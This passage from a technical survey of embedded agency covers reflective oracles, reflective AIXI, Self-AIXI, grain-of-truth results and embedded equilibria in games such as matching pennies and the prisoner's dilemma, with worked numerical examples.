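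Lewandowski and colleagues answer two of the 2015 questions more exactly than the survey does. They define a class of worlds, what it means for one of those worlds to contain an agent, and a way to score the agent. But an agent can score well by watching only itself, so a high score is no evidence that it has learned about the world around it. They also don't provide a prior over worlds or explain how an agent made of a few cells could form hypotheses about the computation that runs it.

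## Reflective oracles and worlds that contain equally powerful agents

If we ignore the agent's size, the part of naturalized induction that deals with equally powerful agents has an exact solution. AIXI has no hypotheses about worlds that contain a second AIXI, because its hypotheses are programs and no program can compute AIXI. But an agent that uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device, can have hypotheses about worlds that contain other agents using the same oracle.

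*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduces the problem with the game of matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with unlimited time, and each has a copy of the other's code. The first could run the second's code to predict its choice, but that code would run the first's code, and so on forever. No cleverer method of prediction can work either, because if the first player were certain to choose heads, the second would foresee this and choose tails, and the first would foresee that and choose tails instead.

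A halting oracle can determine whether any ordinary program will ever stop, but it does not help here because a player that consults the oracle is not an ordinary program.

### A machine that does the opposite

A reflective oracle $O$ takes queries with three parts: a machine $T$, a history $x$ for $T$ to read, and a threshold $p$. The machine can toss coins and can also query the oracle, so it outputs 1 with some probability. The query asks whether that probability is above $p$. The oracle must satisfy two conditions:

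$$P(T^O(x)=1)>p\;\Rightarrow\;O(T,x,p)=1,$$
$$P(T^O(x)=0)>1-p\;\Rightarrow\;O(T,x,p)=0.$$

If neither condition applies, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random. This freedom matters when the probability of a 1 is exactly $p$ or when the machine may run forever. If $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise never stops, the oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.5 and 0 for thresholds above 0.7, but it may give either answer in between.

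A machine can ask the oracle whether the machine itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then output the opposite of the answer. It can ask this because a program can contain a description of its own code. Let $r$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so the machine outputs 1 with probability $1-r$. If $r$ were below 1/2, the machine would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, which would make $r$ equal to 1. If $r$ were above 1/2, the same reasoning would make it 0. The only consistent value is $r=1/2$. The machine then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and at that threshold the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

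At other thresholds, the oracle's answers need not be evenly split. If a machine queries the oracle about itself with a threshold of 0.3 and outputs the opposite of the answer, the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.7, so that the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

### Why consistent answers exist for every machine at once

It is easy to find an oracle that answers correctly about one contrary machine, but there are infinitely many machines, and each can query the oracle about any of the others. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that some oracle answers correctly about all of them. Their proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which we can illustrate with the machine above.

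If $r$ is below 1/2, the rules permit only the value 1 in response. If it is above 1/2, they permit only 0, and if it is exactly 1/2, they permit every value from 0 to 1. The graph of permitted values against $r$ is a horizontal line at height 1, a vertical drop at 1/2 and a horizontal line at height 0. A consistent oracle is a point where this graph crosses the diagonal, so that $r$ is among the values permitted in response to $r$. The crossing is in the middle of the vertical drop. If the oracle could not randomize, only the two ends of the drop would remain, and the graph would not cross the diagonal.

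The full proof replaces $r$ with an infinite table. It has an entry for every query, which is the probability that the oracle answers 1, and an entry for every machine, which is the probability that the machine outputs 1. The rules determine which tables are permitted in response to a given table. The oracle's new entries must agree with the machines' old ones, as in the definition. A machine's new entry depends on its next step:

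- If it stops, the entry is 0 or 1, according to its output.
- If it tosses a coin, the entry is the average of the entries for the two states it might be in afterwards.
- If it queries the oracle, the entry is again an average of two, weighted by the table's probability for each answer.

The permitted responses to any table form a non-empty, closed and convex set. If a sequence of tables converges, and a sequence of permitted responses to them also converges, then the limit of the responses is a permitted response to the limit of the tables. The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem therefore implies that some table is a permitted response to itself, and that table describes a reflective oracle. John Nash used the finite-dimensional version in 1950 to prove that games have equilibria, a result closely connected to the existence of reflective oracles.

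This proof does not explain how to find an oracle, but Leike and colleagues give a procedure that approaches one in the limit. It lists all queries in order and searches a tree of partial tables. A table at level $k$ answers the first $k$ queries with probabilities rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$. The procedure runs the machines in those queries for $k$ steps and rejects the table if the output produced by then contradicts its answers. Otherwise, it tries to extend the table to level $k+1$, and backtracks if every extension fails. Each level has only finitely many tables, so the procedure can revise the early answers only finitely often. The answers therefore converge, which makes this reflective oracle limit computable.

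Reflective oracles therefore do not solve the halting problem. If a machine could use any reflective oracle to decide whether programs halt, it could also compute the answers of the limit-computable reflective oracle. Another machine could then compute that oracle's answer to a question about itself, without querying it, and output the opposite with certainty. No reflective oracle is consistent with such a machine. Reflective oracles can answer at random, or arbitrarily about machines that never halt, and this removes just enough information to prevent the contradiction.

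### Choosing with an oracle

An agent can use the oracle to make decisions. Suppose action 0 earns \$20 and action 1 earns \$15, with utilities of 0.8 and 0.6. The agent constructs a machine that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(\text{action }1)-u(\text{action }0)+1}{2}=\frac{0.6-0.8+1}{2}=0.4$$

and asks the oracle whether this is above 1/2. The oracle answers 0, and the agent takes action 0. The method seems roundabout for so simple a choice, but it also works when the utilities depend on other agents that are making their own choices in the same way. The agent never has to simulate them to the end, so there is no infinite loop.

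When several such agents interact, they play a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, the only consistent oracle makes each player choose heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues also prove the converse, that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some oracle makes the players follow it. They see this as a foundation for game theory that doesn't have to list the players separately, as an ordinary description of a game does, because opponents are part of the program that describes the world, just as rocks and clouds are.

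The converse also shows that the oracle determines which equilibrium the agents play. If two drivers approach each other on an unmarked road, "both keep left" and "both keep right" are both equilibria, and the drivers avoid a collision because they consult the same oracle. Real drivers need another source of common expectations.

### A predictor that is one of its own hypotheses

*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) uses these oracles to build a predictor that belongs to its own hypothesis class. Each hypothesis is a machine that reads the bits so far, may query the oracle, and outputs the next bit. Some of these machines run forever, so the predictor first replaces each machine $M$ with a machine $N$ that always stops.

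$N$ begins with a threshold of 0.5 and tosses a coin. On heads, it outputs the oracle's answer for that threshold and stops. On tails, it moves the threshold up to 0.75 if the answer is 1 or down to 0.25 if the answer is 0, then repeats the process, halving the size of the move each time. Suppose $M$ outputs 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise outputs 0. The oracle's answers for the thresholds 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.6875 are 1, 0, 1 and 1, and $N$ stops at these thresholds with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The first four steps contribute 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 0.6875 to the probability that $N$ outputs 1, and the later steps bring the total to 0.7. If $M$ sometimes runs forever, the oracle's answers determine how $N$ divides the missing probability between 0 and 1.

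To predict the next bit, the predictor picks one of these machines at random according to the simplicity prior. It works out the probability $q$ that the machine would have produced the bits seen so far, keeps the machine with probability $q$, and otherwise starts again. When it keeps a machine, it outputs that machine's next bit. This has the same effect as Bayes' rule. In the earlier example, "all ones", "alternating" and "fair coin" had weights in the ratio 2 : 1 : 1. After the bits 1 and 1, $q$ is 1 for "all ones", 0 for "alternating" and 1/4 for the coin. The predictor therefore ends up with "all ones" with probability 8/9 and the coin with probability 1/9, the same posteriors as before.

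A machine with the oracle can carry out every step of this procedure, so the predictor is itself such a machine and appears among its own hypotheses. According to a comment on the forum post *single bit reflective oracles are enough*, the sampling method works only if one can calculate the prior weights to any desired accuracy. Leike and colleagues avoid this restriction. Their mixture uses weights that a program can only approximate from below, and the oracle fills in any missing probability to give a proper probability distribution that belongs to the class and dominates every member of it.

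The reflective predictor can even learn an environment that queries the oracle for the bit to which the predictor assigns the higher probability, then outputs the other bit. The proof that Solomonoff's predictor is not computable uses a similar environment. As the reflective predictor learns, its probability for a 1 approaches 1/2, which is correct because the bits behave like tosses of a fair coin. Fallenstein and colleagues state the general theorem that the predictor converges to the true probabilities in every environment that a machine with the oracle can compute.

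### Reflective AIXI

For reflective AIXI, a hypothesis is a machine that reads the whole history of actions and percepts and outputs the next percept. The agent plans as AIXI does, but uses a reflective oracle to choose between actions, so it doesn't need to confirm ties, which computation cannot do. If pressing left has a value of 0.40 and pressing right has a value of 0.39, the agent constructs a machine that outputs 1 with probability (0.40 − 0.39 + 1)/2 = 0.505. The oracle must answer that this probability is above 1/2, so the agent presses left. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may give either answer, but both actions are then optimal.

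Leike and colleagues prove that for every environment in the class, a machine with the oracle can carry out an optimal policy. The policy usually has to randomize in places, because a deterministic optimal policy would have to break ties in a way the oracle does not allow. A reflective AIXI therefore has among its hypotheses a world that contains a second reflective AIXI, and gives it positive weight.

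Game theorists had been looking for such a class since 1993, when Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in a repeated game converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium if each gives positive prior probability to the others' strategies. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players whose priors are over that class. Only small examples were known. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one example is the class of strategies "cooperate until turn $t$ or until the other player defects, then defect forever", with one strategy for each $t$. A Bayesian player who expects the other to use one of these strategies will also use one of them. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may no longer be in the class.

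Leike and colleagues' class contains every computable strategy and the best responses. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, say that the earlier paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They provide one for repeated games whose rules all the players know. They also extend the oracles to machines with more than two possible outputs, so that an agent can have any finite number of actions.

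### Learning an unknown game

Players who do not know the rules can fail to reach an equilibrium even with a grain of truth. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing that this is the game, or that there is another player. The first repeats heads, heads, tails while the second always chooses heads, so the first wins two thirds of the time and the second one third. Either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern.

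Neither does, because each has what Leike and colleagues call a dogmatic prior. It gives a high probability to worlds in which any departure from the agent's current pattern of behaviour leads to zero reward forever. As long as the pattern earns some reward, departing from it seems too risky, so the agent never finds out that it would have been safe. Both agents include the true world among their hypotheses and correctly predict the results of their own behaviour, but they never learn what would happen if they behaved differently.

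Agents that use Thompson sampling avoid this trap because they act on randomly chosen hypotheses, and so sometimes test possibilities that a cautious planner would leave untested. If all the players use Thompson sampling, then for every computable game and every $\varepsilon>0$, the probability that a given player's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best response tends to 1. These strategies are limit computable.

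The theorem assumes that all players use the same reflective oracle and have finitely many actions and percepts. Their rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and they must discount future rewards so that the total is finite and computable. Even then, their strategies may be poor after histories that never occur, since they have no chance to learn about those. Wyeth and colleagues keep these limits and, like the earlier paper, give no general rate at which the players approach equilibrium.

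The theorem defines "best" relative to what each player could still achieve from its present position. An agent that has fallen into an inescapable pit while exploring therefore counts as playing optimally, because nothing it could do there would be any better. This standard is reasonable for repeated matching pennies, where no mistake is permanent, but much less reassuring for a robot that could destroy itself by dropping an anvil on its own head.

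### Rules that fix only some of the bits

Convergence theorems for reflective agents normally assume that a machine with the oracle generates everything the agent sees, but some regularities cover only part of it. Solomonoff's ordinary predictor can fail to learn that every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it if an adversary chooses the odd-numbered bits. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026), a fellowship project that Wyeth helped supervise, proves that the reflective predictor always learns such rules.

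Her main theorem covers a more general kind of partial knowledge. Suppose a program gives, for each history $\sigma$, a lower bound $l(\sigma)$ and an upper bound $u(\sigma)$ on the probability that the next bit is 1. A weather model might imply, for example, that the chance of rain after three wet days is between 0.6 and 0.8, and say nothing about other days, which corresponds to bounds of 0 and 1. Let $\mu$ be any process that respects the bounds, whether or not it is computable, and let $d_t$ be the distance between the predictor's probability at step $t$ and the permitted interval. (It is zero if the prediction is inside.) Then

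$$2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}d_t^2\Bigr]\;\le\;\bigl(K(l,u)+C\bigr)\ln 2,$$

where $K(l,u)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the bounds and $C$ is a constant that depends only on the predictor and the programming language. The sum is finite, so with probability 1 the predictions approach the permitted intervals.

If $K(l,u)+C$ is 100 bits, the expected sum of squared errors over the infinite future is at most about 35. Each prediction more than 0.1 outside the interval adds more than 0.01 to this sum, so the expected number of such predictions is below 3,500. That is a large number, but an ordinary convergence theorem would not limit how many there are. Because the size of $C$ is unknown, the bound is more informative about how errors grow with the complexity of a rule than about how many there will be in practice.

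The proof depends on the predictor's being one of its own hypotheses. Kusum constructs a rival that copies the predictor whenever it is inside the interval and otherwise moves its probability to the nearest permitted value. Say the predictor gives a 1 probability 0.5, the bounds are 0.7 and 0.9, and the true probability is 0.8. The rival says 0.7, and its expected logarithmic score is better by

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5}+0.2\ln\frac{0.3}{0.5}\approx 0.167.$$

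In general, the rival gains at least $2d_t^2$ on average at each step, which is 0.08 in this example. A machine with the oracle can compute the predictor's probabilities and correct them, so the rival is in the hypothesis class. By dominance, the rival's total gain is bounded, so the sum of the squared errors is bounded too. The argument does not work for Solomonoff's ordinary predictor, because no program can compute that predictor's probabilities, so the corrected version need not be among its hypotheses.

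Two corollaries follow. When a program correctly predicts certain bits and makes no prediction about the rest, the lower and upper bounds coincide on those bits, and the reflective predictor's probability for the correct values tends to 1, however the other bits are generated. When a program gives the right probabilities for certain bits, the predictor's probabilities for those bits approach the right ones with probability 1. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had asked whether the normalized Solomonoff predictor can learn random rules of this kind. Kusum's result shows that the reflective predictor can, but leaves their question about the Solomonoff predictor open.

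The same method yields a result about sequences that no hypothesis describes. In the earlier example of a fair coin and two false hypotheses, a Bayesian predictor kept giving heads a probability of 2/3 during runs in which only half the tosses were heads. The reflective predictor cannot do this indefinitely. Suppose it gave probabilities near 0.7 infinitely often, but the events happened only half the time. A rival that lowered each of those predictions to about 0.6 would gain roughly 0.07 per prediction, so its total gain would grow without limit, which dominance rules out. Kusum proves that the predictor is calibrated in this sense on every infinite sequence, provided that predictions are given gradually less weight near the edge of a range. An agent in a world too complicated for any of its hypotheses could still rely on its 70% predictions coming true about 70% of the time in the long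 run.

### How much of the agent is in the world

Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI "an excellent (and perhaps underappreciated) approach to embeddedness". Their main reason is that some reflective oracle is limit computable, so an ordinary program can approximate the agent's behaviour more closely the longer it runs. Nobody has shown this for exactly optimal AIXI.

Reflective AIXI's advantage in computability is smaller than it may seem, because Leike and Hutter had already found a limit-computable version of AIXI that comes within any chosen margin of the best plan. A stronger reason to approximate reflective AIXI is that, unlike AIXI, it has a hypothesis about agents as powerful as itself.

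Reflective oracles partially answer the 2015 question of which worlds are possible and what it means for a world to embed an algorithm. The possible worlds are machines with access to the oracle, and such a machine embeds an agent if it runs the agent's program or queries the oracle about it. This works well for opponents and predictors, but it doesn't help with a physical object such as a silicon chip, because the theory doesn't determine which physical processes count as running the program. The simplicity prior and the measures of success come from Solomonoff and Hutter with little change. Goals are still rewards that arrive as percepts, so the agent has no more reason than AIXI to prefer real diamonds to a picture of them.

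Reflective AIXI also keeps AIXI's fixed channels, and considers each action by supplying it from outside. Fallenstein and colleagues make a similar assumption in their work on games, where the agent starts with a model of what each of its actions would cause. They therefore assume an answer to how to locate the agent's alternatives in its world. As a result, two identical reflective agents will defect against each other in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because each treats the other's choice as a separate fact about the world, and defection is the only equilibrium.

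Because the actions come from outside, the agent cannot represent damage to whatever produces them. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives an example, suggested by Samuel Alexander, of a robot that cleans up after a nuclear accident. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Giving AIXI a reflective oracle does not by itself change this, because the agent still plans as though it will choose all its later actions. Wyeth proposes combining the oracle with an agent that predicts its own actions instead of taking them as given.

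He is less impressed by the Heating Up game, in which a box destroys its prizes if the agent thinks too hard. He argues that an approximation to AIXI that controls which computations its hardware runs will learn how they affect the temperature, just as it learns the effects of any other action. This seems right, but it turns some of the agent's thinking into actions. The theory then describes only the part of the agent that selects those actions, and that part also gives off heat.

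The most serious limitation is the assumption of unlimited computing power, as Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge. They say it leaves unclear how reflective AIXI would handle opportunities to improve itself. An agent with unlimited computing power has no use for a calculator or scratch paper. When they presented the reflective variants, Fallenstein and colleagues warned that "the real world doesn't contain reflective oracles" and that real systems will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict one another. If physics is computable, our world can contain only approximations to reflective AIXI. Each approximation would be a finite program in a world that takes more computing power to compute than the program has, so Soares's question about worlds too large to compute still applies.

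Wyeth defends the idealization as a way of separating problems. Some difficulties of embedded agents, such as corrupted code, do not seem to come from limited computing power, and one might solve them first for an unlimited agent. He admits the risk of building a "theory of nothing", since every agent in a computationally limited universe is limited too. One could let computing power grow without bound and study the limit, but he notes that the result may depend on whether the agent's power or its world's grows faster.

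## Agents that predict their own actions

If the cleaning robot in Wyeth's example predicted its own actions, as it predicts everything else, it could learn that it misbehaves in radioactive rooms.

### Self-AIXI

Catt and colleagues introduced an agent of this kind, Self-AIXI, in 2023. According to Wyeth, they meant it as a model of policy distillation, in which a system learns to reproduce quickly the choices it first made by planning, and not as a theory of embedded agency. Self-AIXI has two Bayesian mixtures. One of them, $\xi$, averages over environments and predicts percepts, as in AIXI. The other averages over the policies $\pi$ that the agent might be following and predicts its actions after a history $h$:

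$$\zeta(a\mid h)=\sum_\pi \omega(\pi\mid h)\,\pi(a\mid h),$$

where $\omega(\pi\mid h)$ is the current weight of policy $\pi$. The agent then chooses

$$a_t=\arg\max_a Q_{\xi^\zeta}(h,a).$$

Here $Q_{\xi^\zeta}(h,a)$ is the discounted reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts.

Self-AIXI optimizes only its current action, but longer plans can develop over time. At first, $\zeta$ may predict almost random behaviour, so the agent picks the action that would be best if almost random behaviour followed. As $\zeta$ learns to predict these better choices, the agent chooses actions that improve on them. It effectively plans two steps ahead, then three, and under certain assumptions it eventually behaves like AIXI.

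One assumption is that $\zeta$ learns to predict the agent correctly. The usual guarantee requires Self-AIXI's own policy to be among the policies in $\zeta$, and Catt and colleagues gave no class of policies for which this is true. Such a class is hard to find because adding a policy to it changes $\zeta$, which changes the agent's behavior and therefore the policy that the class must contain.

Wyeth and colleagues solve this problem with reflective oracles. Their class consists of every policy that a machine with the oracle can carry out, and it includes Self-AIXI's policy for the same reasons it includes reflective AIXI's. The LessWrong post *new paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth* describes this as an application that "suggests an embedded version of AIXI".

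Even an agent that predicts itself correctly may act badly. In an example that Wyeth credits to a forum user called Diffractor, an agent wants to get from one island to another. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown. Reaching the other island is worth 1, staying put 0.5 and drowning 0. If $\zeta$ assigns a probability of 0.4 to swimming after a jump, jumping is worth 0.4, so the agent stays put. Had it jumped, it would have swum, because swimming is the better choice once it is in the water, but it never finds this out. Had the probability been 0.6, the agent would have jumped and swum, and $\zeta$ would then have assigned swimming a higher probability. AIXI, if it knew the same facts about the water, would jump in either case, because it plans both actions together.

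Catt and colleagues rule out such cases with another assumption, about the gap between what the best plan would achieve and what the agent would achieve by behaving as $\zeta$ predicts. In the version that Meulemans and colleagues use, the gap after any action must, on average, be at most $1+\alpha$ times the gap after the action the agent takes, for some $\alpha$ below $1/\gamma-1$, where $\gamma$ is the discount per turn. The swimmer violates this condition because its gap is largest just after a jump, and it never jumps. Wyeth objects that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion". Meulemans and colleagues say that proving the condition for particular classes is an open problem, and show that it fails for Solomonoff mixtures.

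The swimmer could also learn by occasionally acting at random. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) adds this kind of exploration to Self-AIXI and argues that the agent eventually comes within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of optimal behaviour, without a special assumption about untried actions. This works for the swimmer unless it jumps at random and then also decides at random to sink. Like Thompson sampling, random exploration is less suitable where a mistake is permanent.

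### One history instead of two

Meulemans and colleagues count Self-AIXI as a decoupled agent even though it has a model of itself. Its percepts change only its beliefs about the environment, and its actions change only its beliefs about its policy.

By their definition, an embedded agent has a single list of hypotheses, called universes. A universe $\lambda$ assigns probabilities to whole histories of actions and percepts, so it gives both a policy, $\lambda(a\mid h)$, and an environment, $\lambda(e\mid ha)$. The agent predicts with the mixture $\rho=\sum_\lambda w(\lambda)\,\lambda$ and updates the weights after each action as well as each percept. Joint AIXI uses the same kind of mixture, and Wyeth and Hutter showed that its predictions may never converge if an adversary chooses its actions.

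The prisoner's dilemma shows what difference this can make. Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. In this example, an agent believes there is a 60% chance that the other player is an exact copy of itself and a 40% chance that they are unrelated. Before considering its choice, the agent thinks it is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and it thinks the same of an unrelated player. The table gives the agent's reward for each outcome, with the outcome's prior probability in brackets.

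| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 (0.4) | 0 (0.1) |
| **Agent defects** | 3 (0.1) | 1 (0.4) |

A decoupled agent with the same overall expectations keeps only the total probability of each choice by each player, which is 0.5. If it notices that it is likely to cooperate, it learns nothing about the other player. It expects 0.5 × 2 = 1 from cooperating and 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 from defecting, so it defects. It would defect whatever probability it assigned to the other player cooperating, because defecting earns exactly 1 more whether the other player cooperates or defects.

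The embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence. If it cooperates, the probability that the other player cooperates is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so it expects a payoff of 1.6. If it defects, that probability is 0.2, so it expects 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, and it therefore cooperates. If it were certain that it faced a copy, it would expect 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

None of the universes contains any influence of one player's choice on the other's. The two choices are correlated only because the agent doesn't know which universe it is in. Meulemans and colleagues measure this correlation by what they call the degree of functional similarity between a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$:

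$$S=\log\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}.$$

In the example, $S$ is $\log_2(0.4/0.25)$, or about 0.68 bits, when the players are alike and about −1.32 bits when they differ. If $S$ is zero for every universe, the embedded agent behaves exactly like a decoupled one. In universes where $S$ is positive, the embedded agent also has a guarantee on its total prediction error that is tighter than the decoupled agent's by exactly $S$, while a negative $S$ makes the guarantee looser.

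The cooperative result depends on evidential decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues chose it because it allows forms of cooperation that causal decision theory doesn't, and because it fits the foundation models now used in AI, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent causal interventions. A causal decision theorist could accept both points and still defect, arguing that the agent cannot influence the other player's choice. The evidential argument for cooperating is more persuasive for exact copies than for players who are merely similar. Two deterministic copies in the same situation always do the same thing, so the rewards for acting differently, 3 and 0, never occur, and cooperating earns the higher of the two remaining rewards.

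### Learning that the other player is a copy

The agents need not know at first how alike they are. Meulemans and colleagues describe two identical agents that play the same game repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each assigns a prior probability $\alpha$ to the other being a copy of itself, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy was drawn independently from the same prior. Cooperating earns 1 more than defecting if the other agent is a copy, and 1 less if it is independent. Each agent therefore cooperates once it believes the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

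Suppose both start by defecting. Let $m_k$ be the probability that a policy drawn from the prior defects $k$ times in a row against a defector. If the other player is a copy, one draw explains the behaviour of both, and the record has probability $m_k$. If the players are independent, it takes two draws, with probability $m_k^2$. The odds in favor of a copy are therefore

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{1}{m_k}.$$

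For example, let $m_k=0.05+0.95/2^k$ and $\alpha=0.1$. After three rounds the odds are about 0.66, and after four they are about 1.02, so both agents cooperate from the fifth round onwards. But $m_k$ never falls below 0.05, because some policies always defect, so with $\alpha=0.04$ the odds never rise above 0.83 and the agents defect forever.

The prior therefore determines whether the agents ever cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior should favor copies, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as a universe with two different agents of similar complexity. They also prove that a Solomonoff prior over universes always contains some correlation between the agent's policy and its environment.

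A decoupled agent can reach the same result. In another example from Meulemans and colleagues, the agent doesn't know the structure of the game, and one of its hypotheses is an environment in which the other player copies its move. If this hypothesis has prior weight $\alpha$, the agent starts cooperating under much the same conditions as the embedded agent. It wrongly believes that its choice causes the other player's choice, but the actual play never contradicts this belief. Meulemans and colleagues think a large prior weight on this environment is hard to justify. Yet "the other player does what I do" is a very short program, so a simplicity prior might give it considerable weight. The two kinds of agent may differ more in how they explain their cooperation than in how much they cooperate.

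### Embedded equilibria

Mutual cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium, because each player could gain by defecting while the other cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each player's policy is the best response to that player's beliefs about the universe, and those beliefs assign the right probabilities to everything that actually happens. When embedded agents play a repeated game and see each other's moves, they come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium. This result requires each agent's mixture to dominate the true universe and to give every finite history a positive probability.

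These beliefs must also cover actions that the player never takes. If two players are certain to cooperate, the probability of the other's move given that one defects is 0/0, so the definition uses a limit instead. Suppose both players cooperate with probability $1-\epsilon$ and both defect with probability $\epsilon$, and let $\epsilon$ shrink to zero. A player who defects can always be sure that the other does too, so defecting earns 1 and cooperation is the best response. Now suppose that each player defects by mistake with probability $\epsilon$, independently of the other. As before, both players always cooperate in the limit, but a player who defected would now meet a cooperator and earn 3, so mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium.

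To evaluate such departures in the same way for everyone, Meulemans and colleagues define an embedded equilibrium relative to a shared probability distribution over possible universes. This distribution might reflect that two players are relatives or run the same program. Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for some such distribution, and so is mutual cooperation between twins. If all the agents in a repeated game also have the same mixture, their behaviour approaches an approximate embedded equilibrium.

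But the definition takes the distribution as an explicit input, and the theory provides no rule for choosing it. MIRI's 2015 question about how to identify the actions an agent could have taken thus becomes a question about which distribution to choose.

The results are much weaker when agents do not know the rewards and see only part of what happens. Agents then approach a version of the subjective equilibrium that allows for private information. But Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium here for some beliefs. Each agent only needs a dogmatic prior like those in the matching pennies example. Convergence to equilibrium therefore does not show that the agents behave well, and Meulemans and colleagues conclude that agents must explore to correct such beliefs.

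### The reflective universal inductor

These theorems assume that the agent's mixture dominates the universe the agent is in. That universe includes the agent's policy, which depends on the mixture and on how the agent plans. Changing the prior can therefore change the universe that the agent is trying to learn. In ordinary Solomonoff induction, the source does not depend on the predictor's prior.

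Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles can satisfy the assumption for embedded agents, and they also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. This is a mixture over machines that can query an oracle about the mixture itself:

$$\rho=\sum_M w_M\,\lambda_M^{\tau}.$$

Here $M$ ranges over machines, $w_M$ is a machine's prior weight, and $\lambda_M^{\tau}$ gives the probabilities of its possible outputs when it uses the oracle $\tau$. A machine can query the oracle on whether $\rho(b\mid x)$, the probability that bit $b$ follows string $x$, is greater than $p$. The oracle's answers depend on $\rho$, which averages over all the machines, and the machines' outputs depend on those answers. Meulemans and colleagues prove that there are a $\rho$ and a $\tau$ consistent with each other. Agents that predict with $\rho$ are then part of universes that $\rho$ includes,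 so they can learn to predict themselves and one another.

When a machine runs forever, a reflective oracle may divide the missing probability between the two outputs in any way, whereas the inductor leaves it out, as Solomonoff's mixture does.

One drawback of the inductor is that all agents using it must have the same prior, whereas agents with a reflective oracle can have different ones. Another is that before a machine makes any queries for its next output bit, it must fix a limit on how many it will make. The limit rules out planning over an infinite future, so the agents plan a finite number of steps ahead and use their self-model for what comes later. Meulemans and colleagues hope that later work will combine the advantages of both constructions.

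Planning even two steps ahead would save the swimmer, because it would then choose the jump and the swimming together. More generally, Meulemans and colleagues prove, without the questionable assumption about untried actions, that agents approach equilibrium as their planning horizon grows without limit. But during the planned steps, the agent assumes that it will do what it plans, which was the cleaning robot's mistake.

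### Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI

Wyeth's proposal, from July 2025, plans only the current action. He calls it action evidential decision theory with respect to reflective oracle Solomonoff induction, or self-reflective AIXI. Its mixture $\xi$ covers the joint history of actions and percepts, as generated by machines with a reflective oracle. After a history $h$, it chooses the action $a$ that maximizes

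$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\Bigl[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma_i r_i\;\Big|\;h,a\Bigr],$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the discount on the reward $r_i$. The expectation covers the agent's own later actions, including its mistakes.

Suppose a robot earns 0.8 for cleaning a radioactive room if it stays in control, but half the time it loses control and earns nothing. It earns 0.5 for cleaning a safe room. AIXI plans to stay in control, so it expects 0.8 and enters the radioactive room. Self-reflective AIXI, once it has learned how it behaves there, expects 0.4 and cleans the safe room.

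Wyeth argues that the agent's estimates approach the true values if a machine with the oracle can compute the environment and the interference, and if the interference always leaves some minimum chance of every action. The agent can still choose badly when something systematically relabels its actions. For example, if a fault always swaps actions 1 and 2, an agent that prefers the result of action 1 will select action 1 but take action 2. The version of AIXI that works out which actions it originally chose handles this case better. Wyeth thinks the new agent's answer is reasonable, because a decision theory should identify the action we want to take if we are in control.

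The agent has one set of beliefs covering both actions and percepts, while Self-AIXI has separate beliefs about its policy and its environment. Wyeth finds that this difference matters less than it seems to. When both agents use mixtures over everything a machine with the oracle can compute, each agent's distribution over histories dominates the other's up to a constant factor. A machine can combine a policy and an environment into one joint process, so the joint mixture includes the combination. Conversely, one can split the joint mixture into a policy and an environment, which Self-AIXI's two mixtures include. Each agent can therefore learn whatever the other can. The constant factor may still decide a one-shot game, where the agent has no time to learn and acts on its prior.

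Wyeth also tried to prove that an agent in a deterministic environment behaves nearly optimally if it is nearly certain of the true environment and of its own policy. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it does not take, as the swimmer does. He thinks a special choice of oracle might repair the result but doubts that it is true as stated. He also leaves open how the agent would behave if it read its own source code and became almost certain of its next decision.

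### What counts as embedded

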